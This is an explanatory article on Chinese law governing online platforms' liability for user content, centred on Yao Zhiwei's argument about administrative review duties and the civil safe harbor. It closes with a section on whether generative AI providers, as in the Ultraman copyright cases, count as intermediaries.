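# Yao Zhiwei on platform liability in China, and how far it applies to generative AI services

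## Who Yao Zhiwei is, and how Chinese law treats online platforms

Yao Zhiwei (姚志伟) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about when online platforms are liable for what their users post. Yao's best-known article, *公法阴影下的避风港* ("The Safe Harbor in the Shadow of Public Law"), appeared in *Global Law Review* in 2018, when Yao was an associate professor at the law school of Guangdong University of Finance (广东金融学院). By the mid-2020s Yao was a professor at the law school of a different university, Guangdong University of Finance and Economics (广东财经大学).

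The article is about a tension in Chinese internet law. Administrative law requires platforms to check user content, although civil law exempts them from checking all of it. Baiyang Xiao calls this a dual-track mechanism. Yao has since joined the debate over whether the rules for platforms can also work for companies whose AI models produce the content themselves. The background to both discussions is a set of civil rules that Chinese lawmakers developed between 2006 and 2020, largely on an American model.

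Those rules apply to the "network service provider", a company that hosts, links to or transmits other people's content. Yao uses the term only for technical services and excludes companies that supply their own content.

### The American model

A large video site takes in far more material than its staff could watch. If it had to pay for every infringing upload, it would have to check everything or stop accepting uploads. Yao gives this as the reason for safe harbors, the rules that limit a service provider's liability for users' content if the provider meets set conditions.

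The model is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998. Congress wanted to give internet companies enough legal certainty to grow and to protect authors against copying that had become cheap and widespread. Under its compromise, a host is not liable for damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it removes material after the copyright owner notifies it. Lawyers call this condition "notice and takedown", and often use the phrase for the whole system.

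Under Section 512(m), a provider keeps this protection even if it does not monitor its service or look for infringement. The European Union adopted the idea in Article 15 of its E-Commerce Directive, which bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. Yao considers this freedom from general monitoring as much a part of the safe harbor as the takedown procedure.

Yao has also defended the safe harbor on economic grounds, arguing that Chinese internet companies should not face heavier liability than their American competitors. American law has since moved further in providers' favor. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned a $1 billion verdict against Cox Communications, an internet access company whose subscribers had shared pirated music. Cox had received notices about specific subscribers for years. According to Xinhua's *U.S. Supreme Court rules against record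 labels in music piracy case* (2026), the court held that a company does not become an infringer by providing internet access with a general awareness that some users may infringe. Because the case concerned internet access rather than hosting, it only partly supports Yao's comparison.

### From the 2006 regulation to the Civil Code

China's Supreme People's Court first tried out safe-harbor ideas in a 2000 judicial interpretation. The first full set of rules came in the State Council's *Regulation on the Protection of the Right to Network Dissemination of Information*, in force since July 1, 2006. It covers only copyright and closely follows section 512, with separate conditions for transmission, caching, storage, and search or linking. A storage host, for example, must identify itself as one, leave users' files unaltered, and delete infringing works after a notice. It must also not know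 or have reasonable grounds to know of the infringement, and must not profit directly from the work.

The State Council amended the regulation in 2013, mainly to raise fines, and did not change the notice procedure. A further revision has been pending for years. It was included in *深入实施《关于强化知识产权保护的意见》推进计划* (2022), an official work plan for intellectual property. The corresponding plan for 2026, *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), still lists the revision as something the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Justice are "accelerating".

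Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law, in force from July 2010, extended the approach from copyright to civil rights in general, so a person defamed on a forum could also use it. Yao calls the article a transplant of the American safe harbor in Section 512. However, Section 512 limits the damages that a court could otherwise award, whereas Article 36 set out when a provider became liable. If a Chinese provider missed a deadline, Article 36 itself therefore determined what it owed, rather than a harsher general rule.

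The E-Commerce Law took effect on January 1, 2019. Articles 42 to 45 set out a notice procedure for intellectual property complaints on online marketplaces, such as a brand owner's complaint that a shop is selling counterfeits. The law does not cover video programs. The 2022 plan included a study of revising the law's intellectual property clauses, but the 2026 plan does not list the E-Commerce Law among the laws and regulations to revise.

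Since January 1, 2021, the general rules have been in Articles 1194 to 1197 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), which replaced the Tort Liability Law. The drafters kept the core of that law's Article 36 and added requirements for the content of a notice, a counter-notice, and liability for wrong notices. The E-Commerce Law and the 2006 regulation still apply alongside the code in their own fields.

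### One notice, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a new film to a video site without permission. The user directly infringes the studio's copyright by making the film available. The site only stores the file, so it could be liable only indirectly, for helping the user or failing to stop the user. If the site's own employees had uploaded the film, the site would be a direct infringer under Article 1194. Deleting the film promptly after a complaint would then limit the damage but not excuse the infringement.

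The studio finds the film and sends the site a notice. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the notice must contain preliminary evidence of the infringement and the studio's real identity. The 2006 regulation also requires contact details and the title and web address of the infringing copy. Because the evidence need only be preliminary, the studio does not have to prove its case as it would in court. A copyright registration and a screenshot of the upload would normally be enough.

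The site must then promptly forward the notice to the uploader and take necessary measures. Under the Civil Code, these include deletion, blocking and disconnecting links, and the choice depends on the evidence and the type of service. A video site would usually take down a film. No statute sets a deadline in hours. The Supreme People's Court has told judges deciding whether a site acted promptly to consider, among other things, how accurate the notice was, how hard the measure was to carry out, and how many works were involved.

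If the site removes the film the next morning, it owes the studio nothing, as long as it had no earlier reason to know of the upload. If it leaves the film up for three more weeks, it becomes jointly and severally liable with the uploader for the additional harm, so the studio may claim the full amount of that harm from either of them. The uploader alone is liable for the loss from before the notice.

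If the uploader holds a license, Article 1196 lets it send the site a declaration of non-infringement, again with preliminary evidence and a real identity. The site forwards the declaration to the studio and tells the studio that it may complain to the authorities or sue. If the site isn't told of a complaint or lawsuit within a reasonable period, it must restore the film. The E-Commerce Law sets this period at 15 days for marketplaces. In a 2020 reply on online intellectual property disputes, the Supreme People's Court capped the period at 20 working days, even when formalities such as notarization delay the rights holder.

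The 2006 regulation has no such waiting period and requires a host to restore the work as soon as it receives a proper declaration. The two procedures therefore conflict for a film, but the Civil Code's waiting period probably prevails because the Code is later and ranks above a State Council regulation. The wait matters commercially because a new film or a live event can lose most of its audience in two weeks.

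A person who sends a wrong notice is liable for the losses it causes. For example, a studio that has a licensed copy taken down must compensate the uploader, and also the site if it suffers a loss. The E-Commerce Law doubles the compensation if the sender acted in bad faith. Under the 2020 reply, a sender who proves that it sent the mistaken notice in good faith is not liable.

Such compensation may come too late for a merchant whose product listing disappears just before a big sale. Ma and Xie (2019), in *论“通知—移除”规则中网络服务平台的法律责任*, a study of platforms' responsibility under notice and takedown, argued that the E-Commerce Law had made platforms remove content mechanically, with little ability to resist malicious complaints. The procedure assumes that notices are truthful, and a platform runs less legal risk if it deletes first. They proposed a duty of care that varies with the type of right,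 the completeness of the notice and the strength of the platform, along with a wider choice of measures. The Civil Code, enacted the following year, partly does this by matching the measures to the evidence and the service, but a cautious platform still has good reason to delete.

### Liability without a notice

A provider can also be liable without receiving a notice. Under Article 1197, a provider that knows or should have known of a user's infringement and fails to take necessary measures is jointly and severally liable with the user, and this liability is not limited to the harm that follows a notice. The old Article 36 used only the word "knows". The Civil Code added "should have known" to the general rule, though copyright law had already recognized this wider standard.

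Actual knowledge has to be proved, for example with an internal message in which an employee mentions the pirated film. "Should have known" is a judgment about what a careful operator in the same position would have noticed. It rests on the duty of care (注意义务), the duty to act carefully so as not to harm others, which requires a platform to stop illegality that it can or should notice. Yao insists that this is different from a duty to review (审查义务), which would require the platform to actively search its users' content for illegality.

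The Supreme People's Court made the same distinction in its rules on online copyright disputes, which Yao discusses at length. Under Article 8, judges may not find a provider at fault merely because it did not actively review its users' uploads. Under Article 9, they first consider whether the specific infringement was obvious, so a general awareness that piracy occurs on the site is not enough to establish fault. For example, if a pirated film is posted under a misleading title on a page with forty views, the site is not liable until it receives a notice.

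The answer changes if the same film appears on the home page. Under Article 12, a court may find that a host should have known of the infringement when a popular film is on the home page or another main page where the host would plainly notice it. Yao adds that an employee need not have chosen to put the film there, because operators watch their own front pages, but that it must stay there for more than a moment. Choosing, editing or recommending a work also counts toward a finding that the provider should have known, since handling the work gives the provider a chance to see what it is.

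A site that sells advertising against a particular film must also take more care over that film than a site that earns general advertising income. The article *电子商务平台经营者的民事责任规范进路*, on the civil liability of e-commerce platforms, distinguishes two grounds of indirect infringement and describes both as expanding. Helping depends on knowledge and contribution, while vicarious liability depends on benefit and control. Article 1197 requires actual or imputed knowledge, so for a video site, benefit and control matter mainly as evidence of what the company should have noticed.

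These rules are harder to apply to recommendation algorithms, because software can promote a pirated clip that no employee has seen. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has translated a Chinese account of what became known as China's first algorithm recommendation case. The streaming company iQIYI sued ByteDance over clips from the hit series *Story of Yanxi Palace*. Users had uploaded the clips to ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, which recommended them to other users in its feed. Those users played the clips a very large number of times. iQIYI argued that ByteDance knew or should have known of the infringement.

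A court in Beijing's Haidian district agreed and held ByteDance liable for helping its users infringe. The court reasoned that a company that recommends content as well as storing it gains more from that content and owes greater care. Liu Wei, a law professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, rejects any general rule that a new or profitable feature brings a higher duty. Liu would look at what the feed shows. If the recommendations are all pirated works, a judge could require the company to explain how its algorithm produced them.

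## Yao's argument about the duty to review user content

Chinese legal writers have often used "duty to review" and "duty of care" interchangeably. Yao begins the 2018 article by distinguishing a duty to actively search user content from a duty to act on what a platform can or should notice, because the rest of the argument depends on the difference.

Yao argues that a provider's duty to review content is different from its duty of care. Section 512(m) in the United States, Article 15 of the EU directive and a draft revision of China's Copyright Law all release providers from reviewing content. If the two duties were identical, these provisions would also release providers from the duty of care, and they do not. The duties therefore differ, but they can overlap, since a careful operator does check its own front page. Yao allows for this by limiting the argument to general review of everything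 users post. Neither the EU nor China has ruled out special duties to check particular content for a particular purpose.

### Exempt under civil law, obliged under administrative law

Yao calls the combination of civil exemption and administrative duty a "paradoxical parallel" (悖论式并行).

The civil exemption has a weak basis in statute. Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law did not mention review. Yao finds the exemption in the legislature's official commentary on that article, in the Supreme People's Court's copyright rules, and in a 2011 opinion in which the court told judges not to impose general prior review or a high duty of care. The only legislative text that stated it outright was the draft copyright revision. The position is much the same under the Civil Code. In *Making the Private Public*, Xiao (2023) also relies on official commentary and court guidance, and wants the legislature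 to write a ban on general monitoring into private law.

The administrative duty, by contrast, appears in many binding rules, which Yao sorts into three kinds. Some explicitly require platforms to check content. For example, a platform that hosts food sellers must assign staff to inspect the sellers' conduct and the information they post. Others require a system for checking. The rules on online trading, for instance, required marketplaces to monitor listings and report violations to the local authorities. The third kind is vaguer. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law, as it stood when Yao wrote, required network operators to strengthen their management of what users publish, and to delete, record and report prohibited material on discovering it. It did not mention checking, so Yao relies on how the regulator understood it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, in forum rules issued under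 that law, required forums to review posts, patrol public areas in real time and employ suitable staff.

Kong Xiangwen (2020), in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思*, a public-law critique of platform regulation, reports that some scholars reject that reading. They take the word "discover" literally, so that a platform is liable only for illegal material it has actually found. Enforcement, however, has been stricter. Citing a later article by Yao, Kong says that the authorities may look at whether illegal material appeared and not at whether the platform was at fault, which amounts to strict liability. The penalties at the time included fines of up to 500,000 yuan, closure of the website, and personal fines for the managers responsible, so a platform would review its users' content even if the better reading of Article 47 did not require it.

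### How the administrative duty enters civil cases

Yao uses three judgments to show that the two bodies of law conflict, although in theory they could coexist, with regulators enforcing one and private plaintiffs the other.

In 2004 a user of a Sohu bulletin board posted an article denouncing a company called Lantian Technology as a gang of swindlers. Lantian sued Sohu but could not prove that it had sent a notice, so the case depended on whether Sohu should have checked the post without one. The Suzhou Intermediate People's Court held that it should have. The State Council's Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services prohibit nine categories of content, and the court reasoned that Sohu had to screen for them by human or technical means, even if nobody complained. The court called this a prudent duty of care. Yao objects that it was in effect a duty to review, which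 the court had taken from an administrative regulation and applied in a private lawsuit. The judges said that copyright disputes were different, but Yao thinks the same reasoning could easily spread to other kinds of case.

*Gangyi v. Guxiang*, decided in 2008, connected the public-law duty to civil liability through fault. Guxiang, Google's operating company in China, sold keyword advertising, and Gangyi sued over an advertisement that infringed its trademark. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court classed the keyword service as advertising and Guxiang as an advertising publisher. Article 27 of the Advertising Law required publishers to verify advertisements. Guxiang had not done so, and the court held it liable. The judgment did not explain what verifying advertisements had to do with trademarks. In Yao's reconstruction, Guxiang broke a public-law rule and so failed to take reasonable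 care, which put it at fault. This reasoning fits a widely held view in Chinese doctrine that any legal rule, civil or not, can be a source of the duty of care.

Unlike Sohu and Guxiang, which lost because they had not reviewed user content, the video site Tudou lost because it had. Rules on online audiovisual programs required licensed sites to employ reviewers and check what they showed, mainly for pornography, violence and politically forbidden material, and Tudou did so. When a user uploaded the film *Crazy Stone* (疯狂的石头), the rights holder Xinchuan sued, and the Shanghai High People's Court found that Tudou should have known of the infringement. The court thought Tudou's reviewers must have noticed that someone had uploaded a current hit without permission, even though they were looking for other things.

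Yao's argument centers on the Tudou case because it exposes a platform to legal risk whether or not it reviews uploads. A platform that does not review them faces administrative or even criminal penalties. If it does, its staff come into contact with the content, which raises its duty of care. The safe harbor is based on the assumption that a host handles too much material to know what is in it, and that assumption fails when the law requires the host to review the material. Yao warns that, under the Shanghai court's reasoning, every provider with an administrative duty to review would come close to meeting the "should have known" standard for whatever its users upload.

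However, all three cases date from before the Tort Liability Law took effect in 2010 and before the Supreme People's Court told judges not to infer fault from a failure to review. Xiao describes the same dilemma under the Civil Code, but relies on the same Lantian and Gangyi judgments to show that courts turn the administrative duty into a duty of care. Yao's argument appears to have held up best on the problem Tudou faced, that a platform risks its safe harbor by acting against illegal content on its own initiative. Xiao supports this point with two newer Beijing cases, numbered 2019 and 2021.

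### The firewall

Yao traces the Sohu and Guxiang rulings to a gap in Chinese tort law. Contract law has a referral clause (转介条款), which determines which regulations matter in a private dispute. Breach of a mandatory rule in a statute or administrative regulation can void a contract, but breach of a lower-ranking rule does not. Tort law has no equivalent clause, so a judge may treat the breach of any administrative rule as fault.

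Yao would borrow a filter from Article 184 of Taiwan's Civil Code. Under that article, a person who breaks a law that protects others must compensate them for the resulting harm, unless the person proves that there was no negligence. Only a protective norm counts, meaning a rule that meets three conditions:

- it describes a duty of conduct clearly enough;
- the injured person belongs to the group it is meant to protect;
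- the harm falls on an interest it is meant to protect.

Yao then applies the test to Article 27 of the Advertising Law. The article meets the conduct requirement because it requires publishers to check supporting documents and verify content. It fails on the protected group because the law's purposes, listed in Article 1, are regulating advertising, protecting consumers and maintaining economic order, and Gangyi was suing as a trademark owner, not as a consumer. It also fails on the protected interest because Article 27's references to verification and untrue content suggest that it covers false advertising, not trademarks. The breach should therefore not have counted as fault. Gangyi might still have won on other grounds, for example by showing that Guxiang knew of the infringement.

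The Supreme People's Court could introduce such a clause for online torts through a judicial interpretation. Until it does, Yao urges judges to apply the test within their existing discretion.

Some administrative duties would still enter civil law under this test. Suppose a food platform never inspects its sellers and a customer falls ill from a contaminated meal. The inspection duty exists to protect people who eat the food, so the customer would probably meet all three conditions, and the test itself would bring a duty to review into civil law.

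The Sohu case is also harder than it looks, and Yao does not apply the test to it. The nine prohibited categories include insults and defamation that infringe other people's rights, so a defamed company can fairly claim to be among those protected. Sohu has a stronger defense based on its conduct. As Kong points out, the Measures require a provider to act when it discovers obviously prohibited content. They do not clearly require it to search for such content. Sohu might therefore win under Yao's test, but because of how the drafters worded the duty, not because the duty belongs to public law.

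### Can a reviewer watch a famous film and not know?

A firewall would not help Tudou, which had obeyed the rules. Yao proposes an immunity for platforms in that situation. Under this proposal, the Supreme People's Court would declare that performing an administrative duty to review does not count as substantive contact with the content, does not raise the duty of care, and so does not mean the platform should have known of the infringement. A similar clause could later be added to the Copyright Law.

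Yao relies on two American sources. A 1998 House report on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act stated that courts should not deny a provider the safe harbor because it had monitored content to prevent infringement, and a federal court in California took a similar view in *Hendrickson v. eBay* in 2001. Yao reasons that if a provider keeps its protection when it checks content voluntarily, it should also keep it when it is required to check.

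This argument is partly persuasive, since it would be odd to treat a company worse for checking content under orders than for checking it by choice. But the American material supports less than Yao claims. It stops a court from holding the monitoring itself against a provider, but under section 512 a host that becomes aware of obvious infringement through monitoring must still remove it.

The difference matters for *Crazy Stone*. Yao is right that a court should not conclude that Tudou knew about all the piracy on its site just because it reviewed its uploads. A reviewer checking for pornography will not recognize most songs, or know who licensed an obscure documentary. But the Shanghai court made a narrower inference, about one well-known film and a person whose job was to look at it. The copyright scholar Wang Qian, whom Yao cites on this point, accepts that reviewers can use common sense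 and professional experience to make a preliminary judgment about such videos. It is hard to argue that a platform did not know about something its own employee watched and understood.

A narrower immunity would answer Yao's main worry. Reviewing content would not in itself raise a platform's duty of care, but the platform would still have to act on infringements that its reviewers recognized, or that any reviewer would have recognized at once. European law now takes roughly this form. Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a provider does not lose its exemption solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith or takes measures to comply with the law. Xiao recommends amending China's Cybersecurity Law to include a Good Samaritan clause modeled on Article 7. In a later dissertation, *Reforming Intermediary Copyright Liability in China* (2025), Xiao favors a conditional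 version. *《电子商务法》“通知-删除”规则之检讨* reaches a similar conclusion for marketplaces, that a provider willing to examine the merits of a dispute should not face heavier liability for doing so.

Yao also mentions the risk that a platform may remove lawful content by mistake while reviewing and then owe its user compensation. The proposed clause does not deal with this risk, because it covers only what the platform should have known.

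An immunity for compulsory review would also not help a platform that promotes content for its own reasons. Mondaq's *Chinese court decision strongly reinforces copyright secondary liability* describes a ruling against the video site Bilibili over the broadcaster MBC's programs. The court found that Bilibili knew or should have known of widespread piracy, and that it was not a neutral intermediary because its recommendation algorithms and curated channels had helped to spread the clips. No regulator had ordered that promotion, so administrative law is only one of the things that weaken the safe harbor.

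### Whether platforms should have to filter

Yao assumes that civil law is right to waive the duty to review. Cui Guobin, a law professor at Tsinghua University, disagrees. In *网络服务商共同侵权制度之重塑* ("A Farewell to Safe Harbor"), written as China began the third revision of its Copyright Law, Cui argued that the American model had weakened platforms' incentive to prevent infringement and let piracy flourish, and that courts had then stretched other doctrines to compensate. He proposed returning to ordinary tort rules, under which a provider that knows in general terms that users are infringing must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The provider could be liable even if it didn't know which film or song was being infringed.

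One such measure is filtering, in which software compares uploads with a database of protected works. One objection is that filters will also block lawful speech. Cui (2021), in *网络版权内容过滤措施的言论保护审查*, replies that infringing copies are not protected speech and that copyright law already leaves room for free expression, for example by protecting a work's wording but not its ideas. Cui considers a filter acceptable if it targets only copies of a substantial part of a work, uses a reasonable matching standard, and gives people a way to correct its errors. Cui thinks platforms are very unlikely to over-filter deliberately, and concludes that the law may reasonably require some providers to filter.

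Chen Jinchuan (2024), in *对网络服务提供者版权过滤义务的审视*, argues that existing law does not support a duty to filter for copyright. The Supreme People's Court has ruled out a duty of active monitoring, and notice and takedown applies only after an infringement. Counting filtering as one of the "necessary measures" would upset a procedure that balances notices against counter-notices. Chen also objects on practical grounds that a filter needs a database of works and cannot make legal judgments, and that the internet crosses borders.

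Chen is more convincing on current law, and Cui is mostly arguing that the law should change. In practice, their positions are closer than they appear. Software can reliably match a full copy of a film but cannot tell whether a critic's long excerpt is fair, so Cui limits what the filter may catch and adds human correction. Liu Jianhua and Zhang Junfa (2024), in *版权“算法过滤”的中国选择*, propose a compromise. They reject a general duty to filter but would let courts consider filtering when judging fault, and would push capable platforms to filter works that draw heavy traffic. *开放创新范式下版权过滤的合作机制构建* (2025) would leave the choice to platforms and the market.

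Some of this may be happening without legislation. According to Xiao's dissertation, Chinese courts have used the undefined term "necessary measures" to introduce monitoring and filtering indirectly.

### The user's side, and review by technical means

Yao's two remedies protect platforms from civil liability but leave the administrative duty in place. Kong thinks the duty itself needs repair because it leads platforms to delete users' posts when in doubt. A platform gains little from any single post and risks a heavy penalty for leaving the wrong one up. Kong's best example is a typhoon warning from the National Meteorological Center. The warning level was yellow, a word that also means pornographic in Chinese, and the center's official post reportedly disappeared because of it.

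That was crude keyword filtering, and software that matches whole films would not make the same mistake. But platforms have the same incentive to delete in both cases, which counts against Cui's confidence that they will not over-filter.

Users also have little recourse. If a government agency had deleted the post, it would have had to give reasons and, if sued, prove that it had acted lawfully. A platform acts under its user agreement, so the user must bring a contract claim under terms that the platform wrote. Yao's immunity would not give users more recourse, and it could encourage platforms to review more content by making review less risky.

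Kong would divide illegal content by whom it harms. For content that harms private interests, such as pirated work, platforms should act only on a notice or an official order. For content that harms the public, they should run screening systems suited to their technology, but a person need not check every post before publication. They should have to remove only what an ordinary reasonable person would see is illegal. A platform that sets up and runs such a system would have done its duty even if the system missed some illegal content. Kong would also require published standards, reasons for each removal, a real chance to appeal, and penalties in proportion to the violation.

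The idea of technical screening comes from Yao, whose 2018 article ends by noting that the EU was considering content recognition for copyright and that some Chinese scholars, including Cui, wanted a filtering duty. Yao suggested that if civil law moved that way, platforms could also meet their administrative duty by technical means, and civil and administrative law would be consistent again. Yao developed the proposal in *技术性审查* ("Technical Review"), published in the journal *法商研究* in 2019. Kong cites this paper as the source of the compromise between full review and none.

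Technical review would change the facts of a case like Tudou's. Software that scans for pornography does not identify *Crazy Stone*, so the platform learns nothing about copyright by running it. If the platform uses software that matches uploads against a database of films, the software identifies the film and records the match. A platform that ignored such a match would find it harder to deny knowledge than Tudou did.

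## Whether an AI provider counts as an intermediary, and what care it owes

A video site stores a pirated film that a user uploads, whereas an image generator makes a new picture when a user types a request for Ultraman, the Japanese superhero. If the picture infringes copyright, a Chinese court has to decide whether the company running the generator made the copy itself or only helped its user make one.

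A generative AI service provider is a company that offers the public a service that produces text, images or other content with a model. Such a provider can rely on notice and takedown only if it is treated as having helped someone else infringe, so this classification matters to every provider.

A brief search found no text in which Yao discusses generative AI. Yao may have written a 2024 article on the first Ultraman judgment, *人工智能生成物著作权侵权的认定及其防范* (on identifying and preventing copyright infringement by AI-generated works), but this is unconfirmed, and so is the earlier statement that Yao has joined the AI debate. The applications of Yao's 2018 argument to AI below are inferences, not Yao's own views.

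### Producer, service provider or both

China's main rules on generative AI can be read either way on whether a provider is an intermediary. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures took effect on August 15, according to Chen Xiaoxia's (2023) commentary for the Dentons law firm in Beijing. Article 22 defines a provider as an organization or individual that uses the technology to provide generative AI services. Article 9 gives the provider the responsibilities of a "producer of online information content", a term that a 2020 regulation uses for anyone who makes, copies or publishes content online.

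Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, argues in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Copyright Infringement Liability of Generative AI Platforms") that Article 9 should not decide copyright cases, because the Measures implement public-law statutes and serve national security and the public interest. In Xiong's view, courts should look instead at what the company does. The label "network service provider" would not settle much by itself, because the Civil Code uses it more loosely than Yao does and includes companies that supply content themselves.

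Xiong gives several reasons for concluding that an AI provider supplies a service and not content. The provider does not store the infringing picture beforehand or offer it to anyone. At most, it shaped the model's style and preferences during training, and a provider that licensed someone else's model did not do even that. It cannot determine what a given output will contain, since the same prompt can produce different results. It delivers the picture only to the user who asked for it, so the public sees it only if the user posts it.

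The last point is a good answer to a claim that the company made the work available to the public, but a weaker one to a claim of unauthorized copying or adaptation, because the model produces the copy before the user decides whether to post it.

Xiong also compares the provider to a search engine, which responds to queries it cannot foresee. But the copy a search engine leads to is on someone else's site and would remain there if the search engine shut down, whereas the new copy would not exist without the image generator. The argument from unpredictability is also weaker for a famous character than for an obscure illustration, because the provider can test the character's name as a prompt before launch.

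Xiong does accept that a provider can be actively involved in one way, by steering users toward prompts that lead to infringement. In that case, Xiong thinks a court should find that the provider should have known of the infringement, whether or not it could technically have prevented it.

Xiong also defends the analogy on practical grounds, arguing that a new legal category would need its own conditions for liability and exemption, and that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write them well. American courts fitted video sharing and online marketplaces into the existing rules for hosts, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive treated large content-sharing sites as a special group of hosts. The European example gives Xiong only limited support, however, because the directive treats those sites as direct infringers unless they make their best efforts to obtain licenses and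 prevent repeat infringement. Legislation that classes a service as a host can therefore still impose something close to a publisher's liability.

In *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, a study of providers' indirect liability, Yang Xianbin (2024) treats a provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, and therefore as having a duty to review content. A provider that breaches this duty normally bears supplementary liability, meaning it pays an appropriate share of what the main wrongdoer fails to pay and can then try to recover the money. If it knew or should have known of the infringement, it is jointly and severally liable. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) also describes ChatGPT as both a producer and a platform, but it is writing about regulatory compliance.

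The double role fits the facts better than either label alone, since the company both makes the picture and manages the users who ask for it. But Yang's duty to review would add to civil law the general checking that Chinese platform law excuses hosts from doing. An AI company handles an enormous volume of material, as a large host does, but its own model produces that material. Excusing the company is therefore harder to justify as fair, even though checking every output is no easier for it than for a host.

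Others would create a new category. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, a study of providers' tort liability, proposes a "new type of network service provider" that is liable only when at fault. Its duty of care would include both responding to complaints and active prevention. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024) go further and propose a separate two-stage safe harbor for AI in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权“双阶”避风港规则的构建*. A developer could train on works without prior permission if it disclosed information, respected owners' reservations of rights, did not profit directly from the works, and paid collective compensation. At the output stage, its protection would depend on precautions such as removing duplicate works from the training data, which makes a model less likely to memorize them.

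That proposal addresses the copying of works for training, which the analogy to hosting leaves out. A developer may have copied a studio's film to train its model, whereas a video site does not need to copy the film to build the site. But only new legislation or a far-reaching judicial interpretation could create such a bargain, and until then courts have had to work with the existing categories.

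In *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, on applying the notice rule to generative AI, Xu Wei (2024) argues that the Chinese rule establishes liability rather than an exemption from it, so courts can apply it to AI companies directly, without an analogy. This matches the difference between section 512, which limits liability, and Article 36 of the old Tort Liability Law, which establishes it. Xu's approach would avoid part of the dispute but leave open whether the company is also liable for making the copy.

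### The Ultraman judgments

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first Ultraman case on February 8, 2024. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the defendant's service offered AI chat and image generation, and produced pictures of Ultraman when users' prompts included the character's name. The court found that the service had infringed the plaintiff's copyright, specifically the rights of reproduction and adaptation. Ma (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, also reports these rights as the basis of liability for an AI provider. The court reportedly awarded 10,000 yuan.

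The court found that the company had not taken enough care. As Xiong recounts the judgment, the service had no adequate complaint channel, did not warn users about the risk of infringement, and did not clearly label its output as AI-generated. The company had also not taken technical steps to avoid producing pictures substantially similar to the originals. The court wanted further measures such as keyword filtering. Xiong reads the ruling as in effect treating the company as a content provider and a direct infringer, and objects that the idea for the picture came from the user.

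The small award is consistent with Xu Wei's later paper *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), which argues that damages should be modest when a provider's model generates infringing content. Xu's reasons are that the provider's fault is negligence and that an exchange between one user and a model usually reaches few people.

The Hangzhou Internet Court took a different approach in another Ultraman case, which involved a platform where users could train models of the character and share them. The court called this a new type of network service. It held that the platform did not automatically have to review in advance users' prompts or what they did with the results. The platform could be liable for helping users infringe only if it was at fault over a specific infringement. It still lost because its precautions were insufficient, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision.

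Xiong presents the Guangzhou and Hangzhou rulings as conflicting answers to the same kind of dispute, but the different facts explain at least part of the conflict. In the Hangzhou case, a user made an Ultraman model and uploaded it to share, much like a film on a video site. Such a model may have a title and a preview image, and the platform can delete it. In the Guangzhou case, a user requested a picture and the service generated it, without any such upload. The hosting analogy therefore fits the Hangzhou platform much better, at least for the models it stores. It fits less well for the pictures that the platform's own computers generate from those models.

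Ma and colleagues compare these cases with a Shanghai judgment to consider whether the safe harbor covers AI platforms. None of these rulings comes from the Supreme People's Court, and Chinese lower courts do not have to follow each other's decisions. The Hangzhou ruling therefore does not establish that a company running its own image generator is an intermediary.

### From a breach of AI rules to civil fault

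The Guangzhou court took much of its standard of care from administrative law. It found no complaint channel, risk warning or label, all of which it said the Interim Measures required. Yao objected to similar reasoning in *Gangyi v. Guxiang*, where the court treated a breach of the Advertising Law as fault in a trademark case. Xiong makes this connection explicitly, citing Yao's 2018 article in a footnote on public law's intrusion into private law.

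Yao's proposal would use the protective-norm test to decide whether such a breach counts as fault. The following application of that test to the AI rules is an inference, not Yao's own.

China's rules on deep synthesis, the regulatory term for generating or altering content with algorithms, clearly require companies to add conspicuous labels where content might confuse or mislead the public. This protects viewers from mistaking a generated picture for a real one. It does little for the owner of the Ultraman copyright, because a label doesn't change the fact that the picture copies the character. A missing label should therefore not establish fault toward the copyright owner.

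The complaint channel is a better candidate. Article 15 of the Measures requires providers to set up a convenient way to complain, publish the procedure and respond promptly. Copyright owners are among the people who would use it, and Article 1 says one purpose of the Measures is to protect the lawful rights of citizens and organizations. But the lack of a channel can only have caused harm that a complaint would have prevented, which doesn't include the first infringing picture.

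Other clauses mention intellectual property explicitly. Article 4 requires providers and users to respect it, and Article 7 prohibits developers from infringing it when they process training data. These clauses clearly identify the protected group and interest, but they do not specify what precautions a company must take. To decide whether a provider failed to "respect" a copyright, a judge must first determine whether the provider infringed it under the Copyright Law, so the administrative rule adds nothing. Article 7 applies specifically to training, but a breach at that stage does not show that the company was careless about a particular output.

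Under Yao's test, the Measures would support only a small part of the Guangzhou court's finding of fault. The court could still have found fault without them. An operator that knows users ask for famous characters can block a few names and accept complaints with little effort, and a judge can treat those steps as ordinary reasonable care. *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (呉 2025), a Japanese study of the case, considers whether Japan, which has no equivalent of the Measures, could handle such disputes in the same way under existing law. The answer matters for Yao's argument too, because if general principles of care are enough, a court does not need to rely on administrative duties to find fault.

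The AI rules also recreate the dilemma that Yao saw in the Tudou case. Article 10 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces, by technical or human means. A company that complies therefore examines prompts and pictures, if only with software, and a copyright owner could argue that it should have noticed the name Ultraman in them. As with films, the strength of that argument should depend on what the review can detect. A filter for political or pornographic content might not recognize a cartoon character, but a company that already blocks words in prompts will find it hard to argue that it could not have blocked the character's name too.

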